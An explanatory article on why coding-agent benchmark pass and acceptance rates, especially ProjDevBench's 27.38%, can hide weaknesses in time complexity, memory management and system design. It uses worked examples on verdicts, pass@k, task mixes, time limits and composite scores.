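# Why benchmark acceptance rates for coding agents can hide failures in system design, time complexity and resource management

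## What does a coding agent's acceptance rate measure?

A coding agent is a language model, an AI system that generates text and code, combined with a program called a harness. The harness lets the model read files, write code, run commands and revise its work. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are well-known examples. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug or building an application, and the agent works on it for minutes or hours, often without further help.

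Researchers and AI companies compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with automatic tests for the resulting code. Most comparisons rely on one number, the share of tasks or submissions that pass. For example, *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on twenty programming projects and reported that 27.38% of all submissions passed. The paper also reports problems that this percentage alone does not show. The agents struggled with system design, time complexity (how a program's running time grows with the size of its input) and resource management (the handling of memory, files and connections).

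### From specification to score

One of the twenty projects is a bookstore management system. The agent starts without any code and receives a written specification of what the program must do, its input and output formats, and some rules, including a ban on keeping the main data permanently in memory. The program must work within limits of up to 10 seconds and 64 mebibytes. Human solutions average 1,659 lines in 18 files.

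The agent writes the files, compiles the program and tests it. It then sends the code to an online judge, a server that compiles it, runs it on hidden tests under time and memory limits, and returns a verdict such as "accepted", "wrong answer", "time limit exceeded" or "memory leak". The agent can use the verdict to revise the program and submit again. Lu and colleagues allowed between 2 and 18 submissions, depending on the task.

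The judge accepts a submission only if it passes every test. A submission that passes some of them can still earn partial credit. Each test has a weight, and the execution score is

100 × (total weight of the tests passed) ÷ (total weight of all tests).

Suppose a program passes tests with weights 10, 20 and 30 but runs out of time on a test with weight 40. It earns 60 points, but its verdict is "time limit exceeded", so it counts as a failure in the acceptance rate. For the final score, Lu and colleagues weighted execution at 80% and a separate code review at 20%, and kept the agent's best submission on each task.

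Many other benchmarks start from existing software. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The agent receives a repository as it stood before some change, along with a description of the change, and produces a patch, a record of lines to add and remove. The benchmark software then runs its tests on the patched code. In the SWE-bench family, which uses real problems from the code-hosting site GitHub, a task counts as "resolved" if the tests that failed before the change now pass and the tests that passed before still pass. Shayanfar and colleagues point out that "resolved" means only that the benchmark accepted the run, since the project's maintainers might still reject the patch and the tests may not cover all the behaviour that matters. Some tests are also faulty.

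Whatever the benchmark's format, the score depends on the whole agent and the machine it runs on. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) collects results for a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The model solved 58.0% of the tasks with the harness Claude Code and 79.8% with another harness, ForgeCode. Anthropic, which develops Claude, found that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 percentage points between its best- and worst-equipped machine setups. Comparing two models by their pass rates therefore requires the same harness and machine.

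### Submissions, tasks and attempts

The acceptance rate is the share of submissions that are accepted. The task success rate is the share of tasks solved, however many submissions each one took. Many benchmarks call the task success rate a "pass rate" or "resolve rate", and readers easily confuse it with the acceptance rate. Three invented agents, each working on the same ten tasks, show how much the two rates can differ.

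| Agent | What it does | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Task success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Solves every task on its fourth submission | 40 | 10 | 25% | 100% |
| B | Submits once per task and solves three | 10 | 3 | 30% | 30% |
| C | Solves nine tasks at the first try and fails the tenth 18 times | 27 | 9 | 33% | 90% |

Agent A solves every task but has the lowest acceptance rate. Agent C loses most of its acceptance rate to repeated failures on one task, because each failed attempt counts separately, whereas a task solved on the first attempt adds only one success.

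If an agent stops as soon as the judge accepts its work, its acceptance rate equals its task success rate divided by the average number of submissions per task. For agent C, that is 90% ÷ 2.7, or 33%. An acceptance rate of 25% is therefore compatible with any task success rate from 25% to 100%, depending on the average number of submissions per task. The acceptance rate is useful when a person has to check each submission, because it reflects the time spent on failed ones. If the agent can instead try repeatedly against automatic tests, the task success rate is closer to what the user gets.

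A third kind of measure accounts for agents behaving differently from run to run. Evaluators often give an agent several separate attempts at a task, each from a clean start. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines pass@k as the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k as the probability that all k succeed. An agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt has a pass@3 of about 98% (1 − 0.25³) and a pass^3 of about 42% (0.75³).

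The true probability is unknown, so evaluators estimate it from a sample. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, describes the standard method. Evaluators run n attempts at each task, count the c that pass, and calculate the probability that k attempts chosen at random from the n include at least one success. This probability is 1 − C(n−c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With three successes in ten attempts, pass@1 is 30% and pass@3 is about 71%. The benchmark's figure is the average over its tasks.

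Each attempt in a pass@4 measurement starts from scratch, whereas an agent that resubmits to an online judge has already seen the verdict on its previous submission. Snorkel AI (2026) publishes pass@1, pass@3 and pass^3 side by side for its Senior SWE-Bench benchmark, so that readers can see how much of an agent's success is repeatable.

### Time complexity, resource management and system design

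All these measures count the same event, a program passing its tests. Two programs that both pass can still differ a great deal in quality. The following C++ code prints the best score so far each time a new result arrives:

```cpp
for (int score : results) {
    scores.push_back(score);
    std::sort(scores.begin(), scores.end());
    std::cout << scores.back() << "\n";
}
```

The program's output is correct, but it sorts the whole list again for every new score when it only has to store the highest one so far. O-notation describes how the number of steps grows with the input size n, ignoring constant factors. Storing the highest score takes O(n) steps, while sorting inside the loop takes O(n² log n). With a thousand scores, the sorting version takes roughly five million steps, or a few milliseconds at a billion steps a second. With a million scores, it takes roughly ten trillion steps,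 or close to three hours.

Resource management concerns what a program takes from the computer and whether it gives it back:

```cpp
void handle(int size) {
    char* buffer = new char[size];
    process(buffer, size);
}
```

Each call reserves a block of memory with `new` and never frees it with `delete[]`, which is a memory leak. One call does no visible harm, but a server that calls the function all day eventually runs out of memory and crashes. Programs can leak open files and network connections the same way.

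System design is the division of a program into parts and the way those parts depend on one another. Here a Python function does everything:

```python
def process_order(order):
    if not order.items:
        raise ValueError("empty order")
    total = sum(i.price for i in order.items) * 1.2
    db.execute("INSERT INTO orders VALUES (?, ?)", (order.id, total))
    mail.send(order.email, f"You paid {total}")
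```

Suppose an agent writes a function that checks an order, calculates the price with tax, stores the result and sends an e-mail. It may pass every test. If someone later wants to show customers the price before they buy, there is no separate price calculation to reuse, so the quickest solution is to copy the line with the tax rate. Any change in the rate then has to be made in both copies. Poor design adds little work when the agent writes the code, but more with each later change.

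The current edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 25010, *Systems and software engineering* (2023), divides software product quality into nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. Correct output falls under functional suitability. The repeated sort and the memory leak fall mainly under performance efficiency, the sort under "time behaviour" and the leak under "resource utilization", though a leak that crashes a server is also a reliability problem. The all-in-one function falls under maintainability.

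The ISO/IEC standard defines time behaviour as meeting requirements for response time and throughput, and resource utilization as staying within a specified amount of resources. A program can fall short of either definition only if someone has set a requirement. If a benchmark task has a generous time limit and no check on memory, the first two programs above violate no requirement, so the tests give no reason to reject them.

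### What current benchmarks report

Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, examined nine coding benchmarks that AI companies used in their reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, the most recent leading models at the time of the study in October 2026. They recorded what each benchmark is supposed to measure and which metrics it uses. One of the nine, FrontierSWE, had too little documentation for this part of the analysis. Seven of the other eight report task pass rates. The eighth, Vibe Code Bench, uses an automated browser to work through the web applications that agents have built. A sequence of actions passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed, and the score is the average share of sequences that pass, so it also measures whether the software works. Of the eight, only FrontierCode and SWE-Atlas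 add scores from written criteria for code quality.

The names for what these metrics measure are much broader: "software engineering capability", "coding capability", "web development capability". In measurement theory, these qualities are constructs, which, like intelligence, researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from indicators. Construct underrepresentation occurs when the indicators leave out part of the construct. For example, a driving test held entirely in an empty car park would leave out driving in traffic. Berndt and colleagues apply the idea to coding benchmarks, arguing that a high pass rate may be good evidence that an agent can implement a described change, but does not establish that it can understand requirements, design an architecture, review code or maintain a system.

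How serious this is depends on what a benchmark's creators claim. A pass rate may be a good measure of "resolves reported issues in these repositories" but a poor measure of "software engineering capability". Berndt and colleagues found that only two of the eight benchmarks, DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual, explicitly state their construct. They inferred the other six from the task descriptions, so some of the broad labels are their own interpretation. They also say that they identified possible threats to validity and did not show any benchmark to be invalid. But when a benchmark has no stated construct, readers must decide for themselves what the score means, and a company announcing a new model has an incentive to choose the more generous interpretation. Berndt and colleagues suggest that ISO/IEC 25010 could help benchmark designers decide which qualities to cover.

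### Saturation

Even as a measure of correctness, a pass rate loses most of its value once nearly every agent passes. Anthropic calls this saturation, which occurs when an agent passes all the solvable tasks, leaving no room for improvement. HumanEval, a 2021 collection of single-function exercises, became saturated early. SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks checked by human experts, replaced the original SWE-bench and became the most cited test of coding agents before it too became saturated.

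On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) leaderboard, which ran most models in the same minimal harness, listed Claude Opus 5 first with 485 of 500 tasks solved (97.00%), followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 482 (96.40%) and GPT-5.6 Sol with 481 (96.20%). Seven models scored 95% or higher. If the tasks are treated as a random sample, a score near 97% has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.6-point gap between first and second place.

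The ranking also depends on which tasks are counted. Vals AI sorts the tasks by how long they take, and 455 of the 500 take an hour or less. On the 42 tasks that take one to four hours, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 100% and Claude Opus 5, which ranks first overall, solved 90%. This difference of about four tasks doesn't prove that DeepSeek's model is better at longer work, but it does show that first place means little when the overall scores are so close.

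Vals AI has archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs new models on it, so the same leaderboard will not have newer figures. Kadam notes that OpenAI had already stopped using the benchmark on 23 February 2026, saying it was "increasingly contaminated", meaning that models had been trained on the tasks or their solutions.

Harder tasks can again reveal differences between agents. Claude Opus 5, which reached 97.00% on SWE-bench Verified, solved 62.1% of tasks on Senior SWE-Bench in a single attempt, 40% more than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8. Snorkel AI calls the share of tasks solved the "basic solve rate". It counts tasks where the agent's code behaves correctly, even if the code is bloated or departs from the project's conventions, so a harder benchmark scored this way still doesn't measure design.

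## What does the 27.38% acceptance rate on ProjDevBench consist of?

ProjDevBench's 27.38% acceptance rate means that 484 of 1,768 submissions were accepted. Lu and colleagues pooled the submissions of every agent, model and project in their experiment, so the figure is not the score of any one agent.

### Projects, agents and submissions

The twenty projects come from an online judge at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where students submit programming assignments, and almost all require C++. The simplest is a program that adds two numbers. The largest is a train ticket system, for which human solutions average 4,204 lines in 20 files. The rest include data structures such as lists and priority queues, a Minesweeper player, file storage systems and interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language. The agent receives part of the code in the fifteen projects that Lu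 and colleagues label "Easy" and starts from scratch in the five labelled "Hard".

The six agents were Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, Augment and GitHub Copilot. Most of them ran GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude Code also ran three Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2. All the models date from 2025. Each combination of agent and model attempted each project once. On average, an attempt took 138 turns and used 4.81 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The most complex projects took up to two hours.

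The pooled rate depends on which combinations of model and harness were tested, because the same model performed very differently in different harnesses. GPT-5 reached a final score of 77.85 in Codex but only 57.34 in Claude Code, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68.87 in Claude Code and 60.41 in Codex. Leaving out Claude Code with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 50.33, would probably have raised the acceptance rate without improving any agent.

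Some submissions also cover only part of a project. The judge splits several projects into separate problems, each with its own verdict, so the twenty projects correspond to 36 problems. The big-integer project has six and the assembly-language project has eight. An agent that completes the assembly project without a mistake therefore adds eight accepted submissions to the pool, while one that completes the train ticket system adds one. The submission limit applies to the whole project, and the scoring scripts that Lu and colleagues published discard any submissions beyond it. For these reasons, the 27.38% can't be converted into a share of projects completed.

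### The verdicts

| Verdict | Meaning | Submissions | Share of all submissions | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Passed every test | 484 | 27.38% | – |
| Wrong answer | Produced incorrect output | 740 | 41.86% | 57.6% |
| Time limit exceeded | Ran too long | 246 | 13.91% | 19.2% |
| Runtime error | Crashed | 124 | 7.01% | 9.7% |
| Compile error | Could not be built | 80 | 4.52% | 6.2% |
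| Memory leak | Did not free its memory | 62 | 3.51% | 4.8% |
| Memory limit exceeded | Used too much memory | 24 | 1.36% | 1.9% |
| Other | | 8 | 0.45% | 0.6% |

Submissions that ran too slowly, leaked memory or used too much of it total 332, which is 18.8% of all submissions and 25.9% of the 1,284 failures. Wrong answers are more than twice as common, so they account for most of the failures.

Many of the wrong answers come from misread or incomplete specifications. In the train ticket system, every agent wrote user management and train search but left out seat management. In the bookstore, agents matched any keyword that contained the search term, so a search for "math" also found books filed under "mathematics". Other failures were narrow, as in Minesweeper, where agents uncovered 3,789 of 3,825 safe squares (99.1%). The researchers attribute the missing squares to an incomplete implementation,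 although a weak strategy could have the same effect because the game sometimes forces a guess.

Compile errors often had little to do with the code's logic. In the big-integer project, some agents left their own test program in the file they submitted, including its `main` function, the point where a C++ program starts. The judge's program already had a `main` function, and the compiler rejects a program with two. The acceptance rate doesn't distinguish this mistake from a missing module.

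The table lists each submission under one verdict, so a program that gives a wrong result on one test and runs too slowly on another counts in only one row. Some of the 124 crashes come from mishandled memory, such as reading past the end of an array. If all 124 counted as resource failures, time and resource failures together would rise from 25.9% to 35.5% of all failures.

### Why the best agent scored 77.85

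In the same experiment, Codex with GPT-5 received a final score of 77.85, much higher than the 27.38% acceptance rate. That score covers only one combination of agent and model. Partial credit, the choice of the best submission and the code review all help raise it.

An agent that submits a project four times and earns execution scores of 40, 60, 80 and 90 never passes every test, so its acceptance rate is 0%. If the reviewer gives the last version 85 points, the final score is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 85 = 89. Codex with GPT-5 had an average execution score of 76.73 and an average review score of 82.31, which gives a final score of 0.8 × 76.73 + 0.2 × 82.31 = 77.85.

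The average student scores that Lu and colleagues list for each project also can't be compared directly with the agents' scores. The student figure averages all submissions, including early and broken ones, while the agent's figure counts only its best. Even for adding two numbers, the student average is only 54.37, compared with 98.80 for Claude Code, but this doesn't show that the agent is better at the task than computer science students are.

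The leaderboard lists ten combinations. The two middle columns give execution scores for projects with starting code and for projects built from scratch.

| Agent | Model | With starting code | From scratch | Code review | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5 | 79.24 | 69.22 | 82.31 | 77.85 |
| Cursor | Gemini 3 Pro | 72.87 | 71.47 | 86.51 | 75.32 |
| Augment | GPT-5 | 77.10 | 57.22 | 73.26 | 72.35 |
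| Cursor | GPT-5 | 69.74 | 67.80 | 82.23 | 71.85 |
| Cursor | Sonnet 4.5 | 71.12 | 60.17 | 80.87 | 70.88 |
| Augment | Sonnet 4.5 | 69.14 | 56.81 | 86.28 | 70.10 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.5 | 66.85 | 54.47 | 89.31 | 68.87 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Pro | 74.57 | 35.53 | 83.80 | 68.61 |
| GitHub Copilot | Sonnet 4.5 | 71.10 | 36.63 | 85.97 | 67.18 |
| Codex | Sonnet 4.5 | 66.07 | 31.88 | 71.98 | 60.41 |

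Every combination scored lower on projects started from scratch, but the size of the drop varied widely. Gemini CLI fell by 39 points, from 74.57 to 35.53, while Cursor fell by 1.4 points with the same model. Both the harness and chance may explain part of this difference. Only five projects start from scratch, so scoring zero instead of full marks on two of them would lower the average by 40 points. With one run per project, we can't tell whether Gemini CLI is consistently weaker at these projects or had two bad attempts.

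"Easy" projects outnumber "Hard" ones three to one, so the overall score understates the drop on Hard projects. Gemini CLI and Claude Code have similar overall execution scores (64.81 and 63.76), although Claude Code scored 19 points higher on projects built from scratch. Including code review makes the drop look even smaller. On the from-scratch projects, Gemini CLI had the highest review score of the ten, 94.20, but the second-lowest execution score.

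### Which projects went badly

Scores for individual projects are available for Claude Code, averaged over its five models. They range from 9.20 to 99.07. Ten of the twenty projects scored above 69 and eight scored below 35, which leaves only two near the overall average of 57. These are nine of the twenty:

| Project | Starting code | Average human solution | Claude Code's average final score |
|---|---|---|---|
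| Priority queue | Yes | 77 lines, 1 file | 99.07 |
| File storage with a B+ tree | No | 3,139 lines, 11 files | 97.87 |
| File storage | No | 2,094 lines, 3 files | 79.11 |
| BASIC interpreter | Yes | 751 lines, 17 files | 77.44 |
| Bookstore | No | 1,659 lines, 18 files | 34.04 |
| Assembly-language problems | Yes | 42 lines, 1 file | 29.01 |
| Train ticket system | No | 4,204 lines, 20 files | 23.27 |
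| Programming-contest rankings | No | 475 lines, 1 file | 18.27 |
| Python interpreter | Yes | 2,377 lines, 17 files | 9.20 |

The "Easy" and "Hard" labels predict these scores poorly. The Python interpreter, an "Easy" project, has the lowest score, and one of the three highest is for a "Hard" project, file storage with a B+ tree (a structure for finding records on disk quickly).

Project size is not a much better guide to the agent's score. Across the twenty projects, the rank correlation between the length of the human solution and the agent's score is −0.34, where −1 would mean that longer projects always score lower. If length had no effect, a correlation at least this strong would still arise by chance about one time in seven (p = 0.14). The correlation for the number of files is −0.32 (p = 0.17).

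The score correlates more strongly with the amount of work the agent did, at −0.67 for turns and −0.73 for tokens. Failure probably leads to more work rather than the reverse, because an agent that succeeds early can stop, while one that keeps failing continues to revise and resubmit. The Scheme interpreter took the most tokens, 13.31 million on average, and its score was 20.36.

### Evidence for the three weaknesses

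Of the three weaknesses that Lu and colleagues report, the verdicts give direct evidence for two, time complexity and resource management.

Time complexity accounts for more failures, with 246 submissions exceeding the time limit. The researchers inspected the code and found inefficient algorithms in otherwise correct programs, such as a contest-ranking system that re-sorted all the teams after each update. They also found agents using C++'s ordered `map`, which takes O(log n) time per lookup, where an unordered table would take constant time on average.

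A program can also be slow for other reasons. The researchers mention inefficient reading and writing of data, such as many tiny writes instead of a few large ones. Compiler settings matter too. According to ACMClassOJ's *关于* ("About") page, the judge compiles single C++ files with `-O2`, a setting that makes the compiled code faster, but builds whole repositories with the instructions they contain. If an agent doesn't turn on optimisation in its repository, its program can exceed the time limit even with a sound algorithm. The 246 verdicts cover all these causes, so the judge rejected at most 246 submissions for poor time complexity.

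The resource management verdicts are 62 memory leaks and 24 cases of excess memory use, together 4.9% of all submissions. Of the leaks, 25 come from a single kind of mistake in the BASIC interpreter. The figure of 62 probably undercounts the programs that leak, because the judge looks for leaks only where a problem's author has switched the check on. *数据包样例* ("Sample data package"), a help page for the judge by LauYeeYu and Alan-Liang, describes a problem with four tests, where tests 3 and 4 repeat the inputs of tests 1 and 2 but add a leak check. The page recommends saving time by running each leak check only if the program has passed the ordinary test with the same input. In a problem built this way, a program that leaks and also gives wrong output never reaches the leak check, and its verdict is "wrong answer".

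No verdict covers system design. Part of the evidence that agents are weak at it is that they omitted whole modules, such as seat management in the train ticket system. These omissions show that the agents did not implement the full specification, but not whether they divided the code they did write well.

Agents can also score low on large projects even when their design is good. The train ticket system scored 23.27, but it has a memory limit of 47 mebibytes and bans C++'s ready-made containers, so the agent has to write its own data structures, and it could fail on any of these requirements. The high score for file storage with a B+ tree, whose human solutions are the second longest of the twenty projects, is some evidence against a general inability to organise large programs.

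Code review could have provided more direct evidence. The twenty projects have 56 published review rules between them. Under twenty of these, one per project, a language model rates readability, sometimes together with organisation. Most of the others check whether the agent followed instructions about the program's name, files it had to leave unchanged, or parts of the C++ library it could not use. Only two rules plainly concern design, and both are for the bookstore project. One bans keeping the main data permanently in memory, and the other bans using the file system as a makeshift database. If all rules within a project count equally, those two are together worth 8 of the bookstore's 100 points and 0.4 points of an agent's average final score.

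The problems the review found are mostly procedural. Some agents saved their work locally but never uploaded it to the shared repository, so the submission was incomplete. Others gave the program the wrong name or included temporary build files. These failures, some of which the tests alone would have missed, are weak evidence of how easy the code would be to change later.

### How reliable the code review is

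Simple scripts check rules such as the presence of a file, and a language model checks the rest. To test the model's judgement, several human experts reviewed the same submissions by the same criteria. For yes-or-no rules, the experts' majority opinion counted as correct. The model agreed with it in 85.2% of cases, so by that standard about one decision in seven was wrong.

Agreement can also occur by chance, especially if most submissions follow the rules. Cohen's kappa corrects for this using the formula (p − e) ÷ (1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, so it is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The model's kappa was 0.710, which is conventionally considered substantial agreement. This value implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 49% of cases. The model's readability ratings also correlated strongly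 with the human ones.

The comparison supports using the model to check explicit rules and readability. The experts were not asked to judge how the programs divide their work or how their parts depend on one another, so the comparison does not measure how well the model recognises poor design.

### Limits of the study and results for newer models

Lu and colleagues used only twenty projects, all from one university's judge, and they say the results may not carry over from C++ to other languages. This matters most for memory leaks, since languages such as Python and Java free unused memory automatically. The agents also worked without human feedback, whereas a developer using one would often notice a missing module and ask for it. They had full internet access too, so some may have found material that others did not.

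Another limit is that the leaderboard of Lu and colleagues lists no models released after 2025, and agents have since become much better at building software from scratch. The closest comparison is *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta with 186 projects in 11 programming languages. An agent receives a specification and an empty folder, and has to produce a complete program without internet access. The reference projects have a median of about 7,400 lines. Ding and colleagues ran thirteen models four times each in the same simple harness, and counted a project as solved only if the agent's program passed every hidden test.

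Claude Opus 5 solved 67.7% of the projects, Claude Fable 5 65.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 61.2%, while Gemini 3.6 Flash was at the low end with 11.7%. Within the Claude Opus family, the share rose from 22.6% for Opus 4.6 to 51.9% for Opus 4.8 and 67.7% for Opus 5, all released in 2026.

These percentages and ProjDevBench's 27.38% measure different things. In E2E-SWE, each attempt at a project counts once, the agent gets no verdict to use in another try, and the projects are different. Ding and colleagues also did more to rule out faulty tests. They had a language model examine the failures in 744 attempts, and it attributed failures in 29 of them (3.9%) to the task. Removing those failures would have turned 16 attempts into successes. A similar check would be useful for the parts of ProjDevBench that every agent failed, such as the bookstore's hidden tests, where an unclear specification could explain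 the failures.

Given the newer results, today's agents would probably give far fewer wrong answers on ProjDevBench, where wrong answers were the largest group of failures. The results provide less evidence about the three weaknesses, because Ding and colleagues deliberately test only behaviour a user can observe and leave the algorithms, data structures and internal division of the program to the agent. The solve rate also does not distinguish a program that failed because it was slow from one that gave the wrong output.

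## How can one average hide a specific weakness?

### The mix of tasks

An overall pass rate is a weighted average of the pass rates on the different types of task in a benchmark:

overall pass rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Here rᵢ is the agent's pass rate on tasks of type i, and wᵢ is that type's share of the benchmark. In the following invented example, two agents attempt the same 100 tasks. Seventy are graded only on whether the program behaves as specified, fifteen have a strict time limit, ten have a strict memory limit, and five require several modules that work together.

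| Task type | Tasks | Passed by agent A | Passed by agent B | A's rate | B's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 70 | 63 | 49 | 90% | 70% |
| Speed-limited | 15 | 3 | 12 | 20% | 80% |
| Memory-limited | 10 | 2 | 6 | 20% | 60% |
| Multi-module | 5 | 2 | 3 | 40% | 60% |
| All | 100 | 70 | 70 | 70% | 70% |

Agent A solves 14 more functional tasks than agent B but 9, 4 and 1 fewer of the other types, so their overall scores are the same. Those scores don't show that agent A is the better choice for someone who needs small, ordinary programs, while agent B is better for someone whose programs have to process large inputs.

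Even if each agent's ability on every type of task stayed the same, a different mix of tasks could put either one clearly ahead. With 85 functional tasks and five of each of the other types, agent A would score 80.5% and agent B 69.5%. With 25 tasks of each type, agent A would score 42.5% and agent B 67.5%.

The weights also limit how far a weakness can lower the total. Multi-module tasks make up 5% of this benchmark, so an agent that fails all of them can still score 95%.

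Changing the weight of each question type can change real rankings too. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026) compares methods of finding the right instructions for an agent's task. Which method leads depends on how much weight one type of query gets, even though every method's answers stay the same. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) tested 15 language models on general questions and found that in 29.5% of model pairs, the model that did better on science did worse on "art and sports". Among pairs with similar overall accuracy, the median overall gap was 1.24 percentage points, but the median of each pair's average gap across subjects was 4.70 points.

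Coding benchmarks with the same label can contain different mixes of tasks. Of the three "feature implementation" benchmarks that Shayanfar and colleagues examined, FEA-Bench uses changes that add components such as functions or classes, while FeatBench uses only changes to existing functions. Pooling benchmarks creates a new mix, which may be just as arbitrary. FEA-Bench supplies 1,401 of the study's 2,487 tasks, so it influences the pooled results more than the other four benchmarks combined.

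The same cancellation can occur between two versions of one agent. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which 50 test items improve by 0.20 and 50 get worse by 0.20, so the average does not change. The paper also cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the median net change was about 0.7 percentage points, but the median of the average change per question, ignoring direction, was about 6.8 points. An update that leaves an agent's pass rate unchanged may therefore have caused it to fail tasks it used to pass.

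### Qualities that the tests do not measure

If no test measures a quality, its weight in the average is zero. Gorinova and colleagues argue that hidden unit tests don't measure system design, because they check local behaviour and can't detect a poor choice of abstractions. Speed can also go unmeasured. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) describes two ways of organising an agent that score similarly on single requests. In longer conversations, their response times differ by a factor of 4.2 because one reuses more earlier work.

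Measuring the missing quality separately helps, but it doesn't show how many programs both pass the tests and have that quality. Suppose, in another invented example, that 80% of an agent's programs pass the tests and 50% are well designed. The share that do both could be anywhere from 30% to 50%.

It can't exceed 50%, because only 50% are well designed. For the minimum, assume that as many of the well-designed programs as possible fail the tests. Only 20% of all programs fail, so at least 50% − 20% = 30% must be well designed and pass. In general, if p and q are the two shares, the joint share lies between

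max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q).

These limits are the Fréchet bounds. If passing and good design were unrelated, the share with both would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. If nobody had measured design, that share could be anything from 0% to 80%.

The range widens with more qualities. If 80% of programs are correct, 80% are fast enough and 80% are free of memory leaks, the share with all three qualities could be anywhere from 40%, if each faulty program has only one fault, to 80%, if the same programs have all three faults.

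A higher pass rate may not increase the share of programs that both pass and are well designed. If an agent's pass rate rises from 80% to 97% and the share of well-designed programs stays at 50%, the share that meets both criteria is between 47% and 50%. It may already have been 50% before.

Evaluators need the results for each program to find the actual joint share. Reynolds argues that they should keep these results if later claims depend on them, because nobody can recover them from an average.

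### Time and memory limits

Many benchmarks test speed and memory use, but usually against a limit, which turns a continuous quantity such as running time into a pass or a fail.

Kattis' *How judging is done*, a help page for an online judge, gives an example with a limit of two seconds per test. A program that takes 1.94, 1.28 and 1.74 seconds on three tests stays within the limit. One that takes 0.01, 2.04 and 0.74 seconds exceeds it on the second test, although its total time is little more than half the first program's. The judge stops a program once it reaches the limit, so the result doesn't show whether the program was slightly too slow or stuck in an infinite loop.

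A time limit can make very different agents look the same across a whole benchmark. For example, agents C and D might each write 100 correct programs for a benchmark with a 10-second limit. Eighty of C's programs take 0.1 seconds each, and eighty of D's take 9 seconds each. The other twenty from each agent take 11 seconds, so both agents have 80 programs accepted.

| Time limit | Agent C's pass rate | Agent D's pass rate |
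|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 80% | 0% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 80% |
| 12 seconds | 100% | 100% |

Among correct programs, the pass rate under a time limit is the share that finish within the limit, which is one point on the distribution of running times. Pass rates at several limits would show more of the distribution, and the running times themselves would show all of it.

The difference between C and D matters once the input grows. If the running time of agent D's programs rises with the square of the input size, doubling the input increases it from 9 seconds to 36.

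### One verdict per submission

A program that exceeds a limit fails, but its verdict may give a different reason. Suppose that a judge rejects 100 submissions, of which 50 only give wrong output, 20 are only too slow, and 30 have both faults. These numbers are invented. The verdicts depend on which fault has priority:

| | Wrong answer | Time limit exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that have the fault | 80 | 50 |
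| Verdicts if "wrong answer" has priority | 80 | 20 |
| Verdicts if "time limit exceeded" has priority | 50 | 50 |

The online judge Kattis runs tests in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. A program that gives wrong output on the second test and would run too long on the ninth therefore receives "wrong answer". According to the help page, this verdict does not mean the program is fast enough. Within a single test, a timeout can hide wrong output, because Kattis does not check the output of a program it has stopped for running too long.

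Another judge, Judgels, gives each submission the highest-priority verdict from any of its tests and ranks "time limit exceeded" above "wrong answer", according to *Managing programming problems*. According to DOMjudge's manual, administrators can choose the priorities themselves. Verdict percentages from two judges are therefore hard to compare without knowing their rules. For the same reason, ProjDevBench's count of time-limit verdicts is only a minimum for the number of submissions that were too slow.

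Masking doesn't change the acceptance rate, because a program with either fault fails, but it distorts the breakdown of failures and how that breakdown changes over time. In the example, suppose a new version of the agent corrects the output of the 30 programs with both faults but keeps their slow algorithms. A judge that gives priority to wrong answers would now record 50 time-limit verdicts instead of 20. The agent would seem worse at writing fast code than before, although it still wrote 50 slow programs.

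Running every test and recording each result would remove most of this distortion.

### Composite scores and gates

Some benchmarks combine scores for several qualities into one, usually as a weighted sum. ProjDevBench weights the tests at 80% and the code review at 20%, so a hypothetical agent that scores 90 on the tests and 40 in the review receives 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80. A second agent that scores 75 on the tests and 100 in the review also receives 80, because the first agent's 15-point lead on the tests offsets its 60-point deficit in the review.

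In the ranking by Lu and colleagues, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 placed just ahead of Gemini CLI because its better review outweighed its slightly worse test results.

The effect can be much larger when a composite score combines less similar measures. *AgentPulse* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) gives benchmark results a weight of 35% and divides the rest among adoption, public sentiment and the health of the project around the agent. Among 11 agents with published SWE-bench scores, the coding agent Cline ranks seventh on the benchmark but second on the composite, largely because users have installed it 3.7 million times. Such a score may help judge a product's popularity and support, but a high rank is weak evidence that the agent writes good code.

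Reynolds separates two assumptions behind a weighted sum. Commensurability means that differences in the component scores have a common meaning, so adding them makes sense. Putting the scores on the same scale from 0 to 100 does not guarantee this. Compensability means that strength in one component may make up for failure in another. Whether this is acceptable depends on the use. Readable code might compensate for a slightly slower program, but not for a memory leak that crashes a payment server every night.

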